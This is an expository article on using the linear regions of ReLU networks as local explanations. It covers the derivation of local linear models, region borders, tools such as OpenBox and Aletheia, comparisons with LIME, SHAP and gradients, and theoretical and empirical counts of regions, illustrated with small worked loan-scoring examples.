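# Linear regions of ReLU networks as local explanations

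## ReLU networks, their linear regions and what a local explanation is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It turns a list of input values, such as the figures on a loan application or the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into one or more scores that are used to make a decision. Training gradually changes the adjustable numbers until the scores fit a large collection of examples. Nobody writes the resulting rule by hand, and it is usually too complicated for a person to follow, which is why people call such systems black boxes.

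ReLU networks, one of the most widely used kinds of neural network, divide the space of possible inputs into regions with flat sides. Inside each region, the network computes a linear function, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results plus a constant. Because this function matches the network exactly within the region, several research groups have proposed explaining a decision by showing the function that applies to the input, along with the region's borders. Others doubt that this explains much.

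### From hidden units to regions

Each hidden unit in a ReLU network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum z through the function max(0, z), called the rectified linear unit or ReLU. If z is positive, the unit outputs z and is on. Otherwise it outputs zero and is off. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the network's inputs, each later layer receives the outputs of the layer before it, and a last weighted sum produces the output score. Networks that classify inputs usually then convert their scores into probabilities, but the exact linear functions describe the scores before that conversion.

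A network with one input x and two hidden units is enough to show the regions. Suppose unit A computes max(0, x − 1), unit B computes max(0, x − 3), and the output is 2 + 2A − 3B.

| Input | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x up to 1 | off | off | 2 |
| x from 1 to 3 | on | off | 2x |
| x above 3 | on | on | 9 − x |

The output is flat until x = 1, rises to 6 at x = 3, and then falls. It bends at these two points, where a unit switches. Only three of the four on/off combinations occur, because no x is both below 1 and above 3.

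Large networks work the same way. A unit that is on outputs its weighted sum, and a unit that is off outputs zero. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so once every unit's on/off state is fixed, the whole network computes a single linear function of the input. Anyone who has the weights can calculate that function's coefficients by multiplying matrices.

An input's *activation pattern* is the list of which hidden units are on and which are off for that input. A *region* is the set of all inputs that share one pattern. A *border* is a flat surface on which one hidden unit switches. A region's *local linear model* is the function inside it, with one coefficient per input variable plus a constant. In the example, the middle region runs from 1 to 3 and its local linear model is 2x.

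With two inputs, the regions are polygons. Jane Street, a trading firm, has published pictures of such a network, in which eight hidden units in the first layer divide the plane with eight straight lines. At most 37 of the 256 conceivable activation patterns can occur on the plane. The second layer adds boundaries that are straight within each first-layer polygon and bend where they cross into the next one, because the linear function feeding the second layer changes there.

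Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, distinguish activation regions from linear regions, though the literature often uses the terms interchangeably. An activation region is a set of inputs with one activation pattern, and it is always convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear region is a connected stretch of input space on which the network has one linear function. It need not be convex, since it can consist of several adjacent activation regions. This happens, for instance, when a whole layer is off, so that switches in earlier layers no longer affect the output. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) assumes that neighbouring regions have different slopes and treats the exceptions as vanishingly rare. Layers that are entirely off make exceptions more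 common than that, though Hanin and Rolnick also find that most activation regions have a linear function of their own. The distinction matters little for explanation, because when two neighbouring regions share a function, the same explanation holds in both.

### What people ask of a local explanation

A local explanation concerns only one of a network's decisions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes it as text or pictures that give a qualitative understanding of how the parts of an input relate to the prediction. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare this list with their own medical knowledge.

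Such a comparison can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older technique than deep networks, to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but the explanation of one prediction showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

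People also want to know what would have changed the outcome. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, express the two demands as "why" and "why not" questions. Suppose the toy network above scores loan applicants and approval requires a score of 5. An applicant with x = 2 scores 4. The local linear model shows why (each unit of x adds 2 points) and what would lead to approval (raising x to 2.5). If approval required a score of 7, the same calculation would give x = 3.5. But the slope changes at x = 3, so the network's score at 3.5 is only 5.5, and no value of x reaches 7. A local explanation with correct coefficients can therefore mislead if it omits the region's borders.

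Researchers who explain decisions through regions use different parts of the geometry. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, use the coefficients to explain why the input got its class and the borders to explain why it belongs to its region. Woods and colleagues use the borders to explain the class. They take the inequalities that define the region, add those that keep the winning class ahead of its rivals, and remove every inequality that the others imply. They consider the remaining inequalities a minimally complete explanation. A loan applicant would get a list of weights from the first method and a list of conditions from the second.

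### LIME, Shapley values and gradients

The best-known alternative is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's score for each copy. It then fits a linear model to those scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. A cap on the number of words or patches keeps the explanation short. The result resembles a region's local linear model, but it is fitted to samples. The user also chooses how quickly the weight falls off with distance, whereas the network itself determines the borders within which a region's linear function applies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the fitting adds its own sources of uncertainty.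 Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies them to predictions under the name SHAP, with the input features as the players. A feature's share is the change in the expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. The shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. For a linear model with independent inputs, a feature's share is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

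Plugging a region's coefficients into that formula gives a Shapley value of the local linear model. This need not be a Shapley value of the network, since the average input usually lies outside that region. In the toy network, for example, explaining x = 2 with x = 4 as the reference point gives 2 × (2 − 4) = −4. The network's score is 4 at x = 2 and 5 at x = 4, a difference of −1.

Gradients are the explanations most closely related to linear regions. The gradient of a score is how fast the score changes as each input changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for image classifiers and drew its size at each pixel as a "saliency map". They interpreted the map as marking the pixels that need the least change to affect the class score the most, and they justified it as a linear approximation of the score near the given image. In a ReLU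 network, the gradient anywhere inside a region equals the coefficients of the local linear model, so the approximation is exact up to the region's border. The region also provides the constant term and, more usefully, shows where the gradient stops being valid. Experiments on the plain gradients of ReLU networks are therefore also evidence about regions, provided they keep the gradients' signs, which a saliency map discards.

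### Five tests

Chu and colleagues set two requirements for an interpretation, both worth keeping. The first is *exactness*, which means that the explanation gives the same output as the network wherever it is said to apply. The linear function that a ReLU network computes on a region meets this requirement by construction, but LIME does not guarantee it.

An exact explanation may still apply almost nowhere, so we also need to test its *reach*, which is how far an input can change before the local linear model stops applying, or how many real inputs the model covers. In the toy network, the reach from x = 2 is one unit in either direction, while from x = 2.9 it is a tenth of a unit upwards. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) argue for explanation by regions in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, but acknowledge that their local interpretation suits only regions with a medium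 or large number of data points.

*Readability* is whether a person can understand the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that a linear model or a gradient "may or may not be interpretable". If hundreds or thousands of features contribute, they say, no user can reasonably be expected to understand why the model made its prediction, even if they can see every weight. A local linear model for a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels already has 784 coefficients. When Chu and colleagues trained a network to tell coats from pullovers in pictures of that size, it was more accurate than a single linear classifier, but they conceded that this accuracy came with "cluttered" features that may be hard to understand. Woods and colleagues use a term from human-factors research, "loveliness", for how satisfying an explanation is to its user, and they count brevity among its most important ingredients.

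The second requirement that Chu and colleagues set is *stability*, which means that similar inputs receive similar explanations. They call it consistency, but Lundberg and Lee use that word for a rule about how a feature's share may move when the model changes. Stability is perfect within a region, because every input there has the same local linear model, but it is not guaranteed across a border. In the toy network, applicants with x = 2.9 and x = 3.1 have nearly the same scores, 5.8 and 5.9, yet the first would learn that raising x helps and the second that it hurts, and both statements are true of the network.

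The last test is *usefulness to a person*. Someone should be able to do something better with the explanation than without it, such as predict the model's output (researchers call this simulatability), catch a faulty model, or find a change that alters the decision. Mathematics cannot show whether an explanation passes this test. Woods and colleagues say that explanations of this kind need to be checked with real users.

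### The dispute over "intrinsic" interpretability

Sudjianto and colleagues, some of whom worked at the bank Wells Fargo, make the fullest case for the favourable view. They distinguish models that are interpretable in themselves from models that need an explanation added afterwards, and they put ReLU networks in the first group. Their argument starts from the equivalence between a trained network and a finite set of linear models, each of which applies in its own region. Banks already know how to examine a linear model. They can check, for instance, that a lower credit score raises the predicted risk of default, and a lender must be able to make such checks before it relies on a model. In their view, methods added afterwards, such as LIME and SHAP, rest on "crude assumptions" and are not fully reliable.

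Woods and colleagues reach a similar position through work on the safety of control systems. A simplified copy of a network may be easy to read, but it performs worse than the original and cannot be used to show that the original is safe, whereas rules taken from the regions are the rules the network itself follows. They describe the network as "highly interpretable" inside each region. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) offers "ground truth explanations" in its subtitle and notes that a network processes all inputs with the same activation pattern identically.

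Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, agree that a ReLU network is linear within each region but consider direct use of the exact partition impractical. The number of regions grows quickly with depth, and a trained network may produce a nearly unique activation pattern for each input. The explanations are then too local to compare across cases. Cheng and colleagues prefer a few broad groups, each with a newly fitted linear model, even though this sacrifices exactness.

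*The Self-Simplifying Machine* (2020) attributes the difficulty to depth. With a single hidden layer, a reader can check one fairly short list of inequalities to find which linear model applies. With more layers, the boundary of a later unit depends on which earlier units are active, and the partition can become hard to understand. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) also uses piecewise linear functions, but it explains a decision through paths, which are smaller sets of hidden units involved in that decision, instead of the complete activation pattern. This allows an explanation to be split into parts.

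Much of the disagreement concerns a remark by Lundberg and Lee: "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". They add that a complex model cannot serve as its own explanation because it is not easy to understand. Supporters treat the linear function inside a region as a simple model in this sense. But the network also selects that function from all the others, and the coefficients don't show how it does this, which involves every hidden unit.

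In practice, the camps differ less than they claim. Sudjianto and colleagues also merge regions and refit a linear model to each group, partly because so many of the original regions are tiny. These merged models no longer reproduce the network's output, yet they are the ones Sudjianto and colleagues discuss when they contrast their "exact and consistent" interpretation with LIME and SHAP. The linear models for the original regions are exact, but the list short enough for a loan officer to read through contains fitted models, as LIME's does.

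## What mathematics proves about a region's linear model and borders

A ReLU network computes one linear function in each region. The proof is short, and its steps also show the limits of the result. A made-up network for loan applications, small enough to calculate by hand, has two inputs, income x₁ and debt x₂ (in arbitrary units), and two hidden units. Unit A computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), unit B computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the score is 2A − B. The lender grants the loan if the score is above 0.

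### From ReLUs to one linear function

For a given input, a ReLU multiplies its weighted sum by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off. Sudjianto and colleagues place each layer's multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix whose other entries are all 0.

Take a network with two hidden layers. W₁ and b₁ hold the weights and constants of the first layer, W₂ and b₂ those of the second, and w₃ and b₃ those of the final sum. D₁ and D₂ are the diagonal matrices. The first layer outputs D₁(W₁x + b₁). The second layer receives this and outputs D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂). Applying the final weights and multiplying out the brackets gives

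score = w₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + (w₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + w₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

The matrices in front of x multiply to a single row of numbers, which are the coefficients of the local linear model, one for each input variable. The bracket is the model's constant. A deeper network adds more factors of the same kind. The formula gives the network's score exactly. But the 0s and 1s depend on the input, so the coefficients stay the same only while the activation pattern stays the same.

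When both units in the loan network are on, both multipliers are 1, and the score is 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1. The same method gives the score for each of the other three patterns.

| Unit A | Unit B | Region | Local linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 |
| on | off | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| off | on | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 1 − x₁ − x₂ |
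| off | off | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 |

Chu and colleagues carry out the derivation for any activation function made of straight pieces. Each multiplier is then the slope of the piece in use, and each piece may add its own constant. One such function is the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

### Convex regions and their borders

The weighted sum of a first-layer unit is a linear function of the input, so the condition that the unit is on is a linear inequality. The inputs that satisfy it fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat surface. Once the on/off states of the first layer are fixed, its outputs are also linear functions of the input. The weighted sums in the second layer are then linear in the input too, so each second-layer unit's on/off condition is again a linear inequality in the original input. The same argument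 works for every later layer. A network with N hidden units therefore has N inequalities for each on/off pattern, and the region consists of the inputs that satisfy all of them.

The region is therefore convex, because if two inputs satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so does every weighted average of the two. Chu and colleagues count 2N inequalities instead of N because a piece of a general activation function can have two ends, while each piece of a ReLU has only one.

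If two applicants have the same activation pattern, convexity guarantees that every applicant on the straight line between them has it too, and so has the same local linear model. Checking the two ends is enough to show this.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) works through one region of a network with inputs x and y and two hidden layers of three units each. In this region, the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off. The first layer's weighted sums are x, y and −y, so the region requires x > 0, y > 0 and −y ≤ 0. The second layer receives x, y and 0. Its weighted sums are y − x, y and 0, which adds the conditions y > x, y > 0 and 0 ≤ 0. Two of the six conditions, x > 0 and y > x, imply the other four. The output in this region is (y − x) − y, which simplifies to −x.

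When a network has hundreds of units, a computer has to find the redundant inequalities. Chu and colleagues use Caron's method. A common way to find redundant inequalities is linear programming, which finds the largest value of a linear function under linear constraints. The program drops one inequality and calculates how far an input that satisfies all the others could violate it. If no such input violates it, the inequality is redundant. The remaining inequalities define the region's borders.

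The distance to the nearest border is easier to compute. It is the smallest result from dividing the absolute value of each hidden unit's weighted sum by the length of its coefficient vector (the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients). Redundant inequalities don't need to be removed first, since their surfaces are never closer than the nearest real border.

### One loan application in full

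An applicant has an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.4. The weighted sum is 0.4 in unit A and 0.2 in unit B, so both units are on. The score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the lender grants the loan. The local linear model x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 also gives 0.6. The distance to each unit's border is its weighted sum divided by the length of its coefficient vector, which is √2 for both units, so A's border is 0.28 away and B's is 0.14 away.

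We can use the local linear model to find how much more debt the applicant could take on. With income at 0.8, the model is 1.8 − 3x₂, which reaches 0 at a debt of 0.6. At this income, the region covers debts from 0.2 to 0.8, so 0.6 lies inside it and the answer is correct.

For a fall in income, the same method gives a wrong answer. With debt at 0.4, the local linear model is x₁ − 0.2, which puts refusal at an income of 0.2. But unit B switches off when income falls to 0.6. Below that, the score is 2x₁ − 0.8, which falls twice as fast and reaches 0 at 0.4. The lender would therefore refuse the applicant after they lost half their income, while someone who relied on the coefficients alone would think they could lose three quarters.

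The coefficient of income is 1 in the first region, 2 in the second, −1 in the third and 0 in the fourth. The negative coefficient is the most misleading. An applicant with an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.8 is in the third region and scores −0.3. The coefficient there suggests that a lower income would help, and the score rises to 0 as income falls to 0.2. It then stays at 0, so lowering income never gets the applicant the loan. Raising income first lowers the score, which reaches −0.6 at an income of 0.8. Beyond that, the applicant is in the first region, where the score rises with income, and any income above 1.4 gets the loan.

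### OpenBox and Aletheia

Explaining one decision requires only the region that contains the input. A bank that wants to examine its whole model needs a list of regions, but a complete list is usually infeasible to compute. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so an efficient method would also solve a large family of counting problems that have no known efficient solution. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network computes more than one linear function is intractable in general.

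Villani and Schoots (2023), in *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*, try to list all of a network's linear regions. They use linear programming to test which activation patterns can occur, and discard impossible ones as early as they can. In their trials, the search time still grew exponentially with the number of units. The search took almost 100 seconds for a network with six units in the first of its three hidden layers and five in the second.

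Every deep ReLU network provably equals one with three hidden layers, which stores all the local linear models and borders and uses the borders to suppress every model except the one for the input's region. Some of the new network's weights must be infinite, because an input can lie arbitrarily close to a neighbouring region and no finite weight would always suppress that region's model. The result confirms that regions and their linear models together describe the network completely, though the new network needs a hidden unit for every region.

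OpenBox, the algorithm of Chu and colleagues, avoids the search by starting from data:

1. Run a training example through the network and record its activation pattern.
2. If the pattern is new, compute the local linear model and the region's inequalities, and store them.
3. Go on to the next example.

A later input with an unfamiliar pattern simply adds another entry to the list.

Step 1 takes no more computation than an ordinary prediction. Step 2 takes more because every hidden unit needs its own coefficients for all the inputs. For each pair of successive layers after the input, the number of multiplications is the product of the two layers' sizes and one more than the number of inputs. One network that Chu and colleagues tested has 784 inputs, hidden layers of eight and two units, and two outputs. By their formulas, step 1 takes 6,288 multiplications and step 2 takes 15,700. Even if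 all 8,000 training pictures had different patterns, the two steps would take about 176 million multiplications for all of them, which is little for a modern computer.

Chu and colleagues describe the amount of computation as proportional to the number of examples times the number of inputs, treating the layer sizes as constants. With 1,000 inputs and two successive layers of 1,000 units, that pair of layers alone takes about a billion multiplications per region. Most of this computation is for the borders. The coefficients of a single score take much less, since they are the ordinary gradient, which any deep-learning library computes in one backward pass.

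Sudjianto and colleagues follow nearly the same procedure in Aletheia, a Python toolkit whose "unwrapper" lists the patterns that occur in the training data. They illustrate the partition with a network of two units in the first hidden layer and four in the second, where only 22 of the 64 conceivable patterns occur. In the part of the plane where the first layer's second unit is off, the four second-layer units depend on a single number and switch on one after another as it passes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. The third of these units therefore can't be on in that part of the plane while the first is off.

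For each region, Aletheia also reports how many training examples the region contains, the average and spread of their outcomes, and how well the local linear model predicts, both inside the region and on all the training data. These figures are the toolkit's main addition to OpenBox, apart from its procedure for merging regions. They help a user judge whether a region contains enough data for its linear model to be worth reading.

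Both lists leave out regions without training data. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network on points that form two concentric circles, and their picture of its regions has large areas with no listed model. If a new input falls into such an area, the formula still gives its exact local linear model, but no training example in that region supports the model, and the network itself may be badly wrong there.

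### When neighbouring regions share a function

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) establishes when neighbouring regions share a linear function, starting from what changes at a border. One hidden unit switches on or off there, and the coefficients of the local linear model change by a multiple of that unit's coefficients. The multiple is how strongly the unit's output affects the final score.

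In the loan network, for example, unit B's coefficients are (1, 1), and its output enters the score with weight −1. When B switches on, the score's coefficients for income and debt each fall by 1, from (2, −2) to (1, −3). An input variable that doesn't affect the switching unit would keep its coefficient.

The function stays the same across the border only if the multiple is zero. Grillo and Montúfar prove that, for almost all choices of weights, this requires a layer whose units are all off at the border. For example, suppose the lender passes the loan score through one more ReLU, which turns negative scores into 0. This unit forms a layer of its own and is off for every refused applicant, so they all share the function 0, although units A and B show three different patterns among them. The refused applicants therefore occupy a single linear region, which is not convex. An applicant with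 no income and no debt is refused, as is one with an income of 1.4 and a debt of 0.8, but the applicant halfway between them scores 0.5 and gets the loan.

In this case, an explanation based on activation patterns would include borders that make no difference. A refused applicant with A and B both off would be told that their result depends on income plus debt staying at or below 1, yet the same linear function applies on both sides of that line. A list of conditions should therefore omit borders where the coefficients stay the same, which can be checked just by comparing the two local linear models.

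Stargalla and colleagues find six definitions of a linear region in the literature. Some count activation patterns, while others count areas where the network computes a single linear function, and these differ on whether an area must be connected or convex. Their six-unit example network has seven activation regions but computes only three linear functions. Some of its weights are zero, and two opposite units switch along the same line, so the theorem that holds for almost all weights does not apply to it.

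Two of those seven regions have no area. One is the ray on which x is positive and y is exactly 0. All the second-layer units are off there, and the formula gives the constant 0, which is correct on the ray. Immediately above and below the ray, the output is −y, so the true coefficient of y is −1. The explanation matches the network on its whole region but gives the wrong effect for any change in y. Few inputs lie exactly on a border, but the problem could arise in data with many exact zeros or rounded values.

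### Probabilities, several classes and other networks

Most classifiers convert their scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each class's score and divides by the sum of these powers, so the results add up to 1. The probabilities are therefore not linear in the input, even inside one region. The logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities is linear there, because it equals the difference between their scores.

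Only differences between the classes' scores affect the prediction. Adding the same function to every class's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes every class's coefficients. Suppose income has coefficient 3 in the score for approval and 5 in the score for refusal. Someone who looked only at the approval score would conclude that income helps, but each extra unit of income raises the refusal score by 2 more than the approval score. Chu and colleagues present each class's own coefficients as its decision features, which can lead readers to make this mistake.

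*Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) uses the differences between classes' coefficients instead. When there are more than two classes, it averages the differences between one class and each of its rivals. The paper treats a positive average as evidence that the feature supports that class over any other, but the average can be positive even when the feature favours a rival. If a feature has coefficients 1, 2 and −3 for three classes, the first class's average is (−1 + 4)/2 = 1.5, yet increasing the feature raises the second class's probability relative to the first's. To explain why one class won, the difference from the runner-up is usually more informative than the average.

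Cong and colleagues also show how to find the coefficients without access to the weights. Inside a region, each query to the network gives one linear equation for the difference between two classes. With d input variables, there are d coefficients and a constant to find, so d + 1 suitable queries from the same region determine them. Additional queries check that the points share a region, because equations from different regions will almost certainly contradict one another. The solution is exact with probability 1. It gives only the differences between classes, because a single class's coefficients cannot be determined from the probabilities.

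The derivation depends on activation functions made of straight pieces. Convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small set of weights at every position, meet this condition if they use ReLUs. Villani and Schoots extend their theorem to these networks and to recurrent networks. The derivation does not work for hidden units with a smooth curve, such as the sigmoid, because the slope changes with the input and no multiplier stays the same throughout a region. A network with such units still has a gradient at each input, but the linear function built from that gradient only approximates the network once the input changes.

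The result also does not hold for networks with attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different parts of a text. Attention multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, and the product of two linear functions is generally quadratic. It also normally applies a softmax, which is nonlinear, inside the network. Fixing the on/off states of any ReLUs elsewhere in a transformer therefore does not make the whole network linear.

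### Shapley values within a region

Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for a whole network. A direct calculation needs the network's output for every combination of known and unknown features, so each added feature doubles the work, and 20 features give more than a million combinations. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that the problem is NP-hard or similarly intractable for ReLU networks, even in versions that treat unknown features very simply. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes upper and lower bounds on the values and tightens them until they meet. This can also take exponential time, but for a linear model the bounds meet in the first round. The same can happen in a ReLU network when each branch of the calculation lies inside one linear piece.

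Villani and Schoots exploit this linearity directly. They take an input in a region and compare it only with background data from the same region. The rule for linear models then applies with the region's own coefficients, and feature i has the Shapley value

aᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ),

where aᵢ is the feature's coefficient, xᵢ its value for this input and mᵢ its average in the background data. Once the averages are known, each feature takes one subtraction and one multiplication.

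Their proposition omits a condition that the formula needs. A Shapley value compares mixtures that take some features from the input and the rest from the background, and these mixtures must also lie in the region. They can fall outside it even when the input and the background are both inside. For example, suppose the loan applicant with an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.4 is compared with one background applicant, who has an income of 1.0 and a debt of 0.1. Units A and B are on for both, and the formula gives −0.20 for income and −0.90 for debt. But the mixture with an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.1 adds up to 0.9, which switches unit B off. With the network's real outputs for the mixtures, the Shapley values are −0.25 for income and −0.85 for debt. Both pairs add up to −1.10, the difference between the two applicants' scores, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

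These mixtures are the corners of a box, and the formula is correct if that box lies inside the region for every background example. Convexity does not guarantee this, because it concerns only straight lines between inputs. With a background applicant at an income of 0.9 and a debt of 0.3, for instance, the box lies inside the region, and the values of −0.1 and −0.3 are exact. A program can verify the condition from the region's inequalities without trying all the corners. For each inequality, it picks the least favourable value of each feature separately and checks whether the inequality still holds.

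Restricting the background data also changes what the values mean. They then show how the applicant differs from others in the same region, but a lender would more often want a comparison with the average applicant.

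## How many regions trained networks have and how many inputs share one

A local linear model is more useful when many real inputs share its region. If a thousand loan applicants fall into one region, they all get the same coefficients, so a loan officer only has to study those coefficients once. If every applicant falls into a different region, the officer has to study new coefficients for each one and has no other cases to check them against.

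### The worst case and the average

A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N activation patterns. It can have just one region, for instance if all its weights are zero.

Depth raises the maximum number of regions by folding the input. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, and its first two hidden units together produce 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5). This sum rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 0.5 to 1. The next layer receives every value twice, so any bend it adds appears in both halves. If it folds its input in the same way, the result has two peaks, and a third such layer makes four. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes a construction by Telgarsky that makes a sawtooth with 2^n teeth from 3n + 4 hidden units. With 34 units, that is 1,024 teeth, whereas a single hidden layer of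 34 units divides a line into at most 35 regions.

Montúfar and his co-authors prove a similar result for more inputs in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014). If a network has n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of n units each, and n is at least n₀, the maximum number of regions grows at least in proportion to

(n/n₀)^((L−1)n₀) × n^(n₀).

The number of layers is in the exponent, so the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) also describes an earlier bound by Pascanu and colleagues, which is exponential in depth too, but its first exponent is only L − 1. With two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units each, the newer formula gives about 67 million and the older one about 262,000. Both leave out constant factors, so these figures are only rough.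 A single hidden layer with the same 96 units can make at most 4,657 regions.

Only carefully chosen weights produce such large numbers. When Hanin and Rolnick added a little random noise to the weights of the sawtooth network, the number of linear pieces fell sharply. They also prove that, with random weights like those a network has before training, the average number of regions along a line is proportional to the number of hidden units, regardless of depth. A unit's weighted sum typically doesn't rise and fall often enough to cross zero many times, so each unit adds a roughly constant number of borders, and a deeper layer adds to the number of regions instead of multiplying it.

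In their other 2019 paper, on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick extend the result to higher dimensions. According to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, the expected number of regions grows at most in proportion to

(TN)^(n₀) / n₀!

if there are more hidden units than inputs, and to 2^N otherwise. T is a constant that depends on the network's parameters. If T is 1, the formula gives 4,608 for the network with two inputs and 96 hidden units, almost the same as the maximum for a single layer. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, counted every region of such a network in the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Before training, there were about 1,151.

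Trained networks also need many more hidden units than the theoretical maximum number of regions implies. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers to reproduce one-input functions made of a known number of straight pieces. For 16 pieces, their bound does not rule out a network with five hidden units, but the smallest network that succeeded had 144. For 24 pieces, no network succeeded, although the largest had 192 units.

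These results are less reassuring for networks with many inputs, because the number of inputs is the exponent in the formula for the average. With 35 inputs, 160 hidden units and T = 1, the formula allows about 10^37 regions. If an image network has fewer hidden units than pixels, the limit is 2^N, which is just the number of conceivable patterns. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, also point out that image networks often have at least 1,000 inputs, so even a region count that grows polynomially with the number of units becomes very large. The actual average may be far below these limits, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is small enough for many inputs to share a region.

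### Distance to the nearest border

Hanin and Rolnick also give a lower bound on the average distance from an input to the nearest border. For a network with random weights and N hidden units, and an input chosen at random from the unit cube, the bound is C/N, where C is a positive constant. Doubling the number of hidden units therefore halves this bound.

They then measured the distance to the nearest border in networks learning to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, whose pictures have 784 pixels each. Over 10,000 random points, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. Points from the training or test pictures gave similar results. For a network with N = 192 hidden units, this range is 0.002 to 0.008. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in the usual 256 levels, one level is 0.004, so changing one pixel by two levels moves the input about as far as the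 nearest border. Most such changes don't cross that border, because they would have to point almost straight at it.

During training, the number of regions along a line first fell and then rose, while the distance to the nearest border rose and then fell. Neither moved far from its starting value, even though the networks reached 95% to 98% accuracy on test images. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that a network may first learn broad patterns and later fit small regions to individual examples.

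The distance to the nearest border is a strict measure of how far a local explanation applies, because the coefficients may barely change when an input crosses that border. In that case the explanation is no longer exact, but it may remain a good approximation across many more borders.

### Why exact counts are rare

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions exactly is intractable and show that estimating their number is also hard. With one hidden layer, a computer can quickly decide whether there is more than one region, but a fast way to estimate how many there are would settle long-standing open questions about the cells into which flat surfaces divide a space. With two or more hidden layers, no efficient method can guarantee an estimate within an exponential factor of the true number, unless common assumptions in complexity theory are false. For three of their six definitions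 of a region, the memory needed for counting grows only polynomially with the size of the network, though counting may still take exponential time.

Exact counts therefore come from very small networks. In *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Serra and colleagues counted the regions of trained digit networks with only 22 hidden units, on a machine with 40 processors and 132 GB of memory. Qi and colleagues start from one region, cross each of its borders into the neighbouring regions, and repeat this until they find no new ones. They used this method for networks with two or three inputs and up to 96 hidden units.

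Different papers may also count regions using different definitions. Depending on the definition, the six-unit example network of Stargalla and colleagues has between three and seven regions.

OpenBox and Aletheia avoid most of these problems by listing only the patterns that occur in the training data, but their counts cannot exceed the number of training examples.

### Counts from OpenBox and Aletheia

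Chu and colleagues used OpenBox on networks with ten hidden units, trained on pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They found 78 of the 1,024 possible patterns for ankle boots and bags and 23 for coats and pullovers. Sudjianto and colleagues used Aletheia on four benchmark data sets, including credit data from FICO, a credit-scoring company. The last column of the table shows the average number of training examples per region.

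| Source | Data | Inputs | Hidden units | Training examples | Regions found | Examples per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Ankle boots and bags | 784 | 10 | 8,000 | 78 | 103 |
| Chu and colleagues | Coats and pullovers | 784 | 10 | 8,000 | 23 | 348 |
| Chu and colleagues | Synthetic points | 2 | 22 | 20,000 | 266 | 75 |
| Sudjianto and colleagues | Wave | 1 | 160 | 1,600 | 64 | 25 |
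| Sudjianto and colleagues | Concentric circles | 2 | 160 | 1,600 | 530 | 3.0 |
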